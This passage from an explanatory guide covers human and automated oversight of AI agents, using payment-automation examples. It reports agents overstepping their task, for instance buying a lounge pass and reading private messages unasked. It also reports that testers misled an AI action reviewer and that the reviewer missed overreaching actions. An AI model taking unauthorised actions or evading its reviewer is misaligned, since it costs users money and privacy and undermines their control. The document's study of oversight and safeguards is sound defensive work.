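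But expertise may not help much against approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a stream of small ones.

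Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

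The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also testing whether its automated reviewer should replace permission requests, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

People without a technical background also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action let 40% of these overreaching actions through. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, particularly since it cost them nothing.

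Another group in the same experiment could write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average compared with 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the figures for each group. The high share of "ask" rules is still a warning that a manager who can't decide whether an agent should do something may choose "ask" and leave the decision to a busier colleague later.

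### Is approval mostly ceremony?

*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that human approval of agents' actions isn't working as a meaningful control. It cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users accept 93% of requests. On this view, an approval step mainly gives the company someone to blame. For example, if an employee approves 300 payments and the 212th goes to a thief, the log shows that a human authorised it.

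Approval requests can even make an agent less safe, because people look for ways to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

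Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its data, experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This kind of supervision works well for software, where a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but interrupting a payment agent after a wire transfer has gone out is too late.

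The evidence against asking a person for approval hundreds of times a day is much stronger than the evidence against asking 15 times. It also suggests that a company should measure its reviewers' performance. It can start by tracking override rates and response times, as IMDA recommends. Response times are useful because an employee who approves a $50,000 payment in four seconds hasn't opened the invoice.

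Planted errors, like the deliberately bad drafts in the refund example, are a more direct test. The furniture maker could add one false request a day, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived, and count how many the reviewer rejects. The payment software has to block planted payments even if the reviewer approves them. Knowing that some requests are bad also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. If they still miss many, the company can reduce the number of requests, improve the screen or require a written reason for each approval, which IMDA suggests for high-risk actions.

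Another response is to have an AI reviewer, instead of a person, handle most approvals. In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but a second agent reviewed them and approved 713. After the seven rejections, the programming agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

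The sandbox enforces its limits, but the AI reviewer depends on a model behaving as intended. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it does not guarantee security. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

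*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 systems, concludes that commercial agents tend to offer only constant permission requests or AI guardrails that users can't always control. For routine work such as paying invoices, fixed rules are a third option. An AI reviewer can then check the actions the rules don't settle, and a person can decide the few high-stakes cases.

The company should also set a daily limit on approved payments and require a second employee for anything above it, which would cap the loss when a reviewer approves fraudulent requests. Suppose an attacker sends ten fraudulent requests of $20,000 each and the reviewer approves 24% of them, as with the best screen above. Without the limit, the expected loss is 10 × 0.24 × $20,000 = $48,000, more than the agent could pay by itself in a day.

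### Widening the limits one at a time

A new agent should start in advice-only mode, in which it recommends what to do and an employee does the work as before. The employee should decide before seeing the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance on AI. It also makes comparing the employee's decision with the agent's recommendation more meaningful, because an employee who sees the agent's answer first may copy it.

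Someone then has to examine each disagreement, since the employee may have been wrong. The seriousness of the mistake also matters. Putting a payment in the wrong expense category is a nuisance, but paying the same invoice twice should delay any expansion.

The furniture maker could reach its full policy in these stages:

1. The agent recommends payments and an employee makes them.
2. The agent prepares payments and an employee releases each one.
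3. The agent pays invoices of up to $500 by itself, up to a total of $4,000 a day.
4. The daily total rises to $40,000.
5. The limit on each payment rises to $5,000.

Raising one limit at a time makes problems easier to trace. If the company raised both limits in the same week and errors doubled, it wouldn't know whether larger invoices or the heavier workload caused the increase.

A company can also widen access by user, tool or system. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced programming agents in October 2025. At first only its own staff could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to external tools. GovTech used this phase to build central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools. It then began extending the agents to developers at other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

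### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent makes N payments without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because even an unreliable agent can be lucky. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the formula for the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out:

(1 − ε)^N = δ

Here ε is the failure rate and δ is the chance that an agent with that rate would complete all N payments without a failure. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and ε is close to 3 ÷ N unless N is small.

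| Runs with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ten clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because an agent that fails one time in four would still manage them about 6% of the time. To claim a failure rate below about 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 independent runs with no failures, which takes 60 working days at 50 invoices a day. The same reasoning applies to reviewers. An employee who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still be missing as many as 14% of errors.

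If one of the runs fails, the company needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. It can't restart the count and wait for 3,000 clean payments in a row, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% will eventually produce such a streak, on average after about 19,000 payments.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work, and neither is quite true. If 3,000 invoices come from 12 suppliers who use the same form every week, the company has tested closer to 12 cases than 3,000. Runs from a quiet spring may not include the credit notes and disputed bills that arrive in December. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also points out that a failure rate measured under human review can differ from the rate without it. For example, an employee might throw out unreadable invoices before the agent receives them.

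The company should decide beforehand what counts as a failure and which runs to include. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) explains that a count can be interpreted only with its sampling rule, the behaviour being tested and the definition of an error. For example, "no serious errors in the pilot" could mean that someone checked 3,000 payments against the bank statement and found none, or that there were 40 payments and nobody complained.

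A record of runs without errors can justify requiring fewer approvals within a fixed limit, but not removing the limit, because processing three thousand genuine invoices doesn't test how the agent handles a forged one.

### When to cut the limits back

A company should choose the triggers for cutting back before it widens anything, because after six good months a manager will be tempted to explain a bad payment away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The furniture maker could use these:

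| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong supplier or pays an invoice twice | It can only prepare payments until someone finds the cause |
| The agent repeatedly attempts actions outside its list | The software suspends its login and alerts the owner |
| Reviewers miss more than one in ten planted errors | The company sends them fewer requests and lowers the limit on payments they can approve |
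| A new version of the model or a tool arrives | The agent returns to advice-only mode or a much lower daily total |

Software or any employee on duty should be able to lower the limits immediately, but only the owner should be able to restore them. A false alarm then delays some invoices at most.

IMDA recommends a review after changes to the model, tools, business or law, and after a drop in performance. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. That is sensible if software enforces the important limits. But if a company relies on a sentence in the prompt to stop large payments, editing that sentence is a major change.

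Clean runs count only for the model version that produced them. The company has to start a new count when it changes models, because a new model may be better on average and still fail on the one supplier whose invoices list the tax separately. It should also repeat the tests of its limits and keep the previous version available in case it needs to switch back. The agent can keep paying small invoices in the meantime, because the payment software enforces the daily total whichever model is running.
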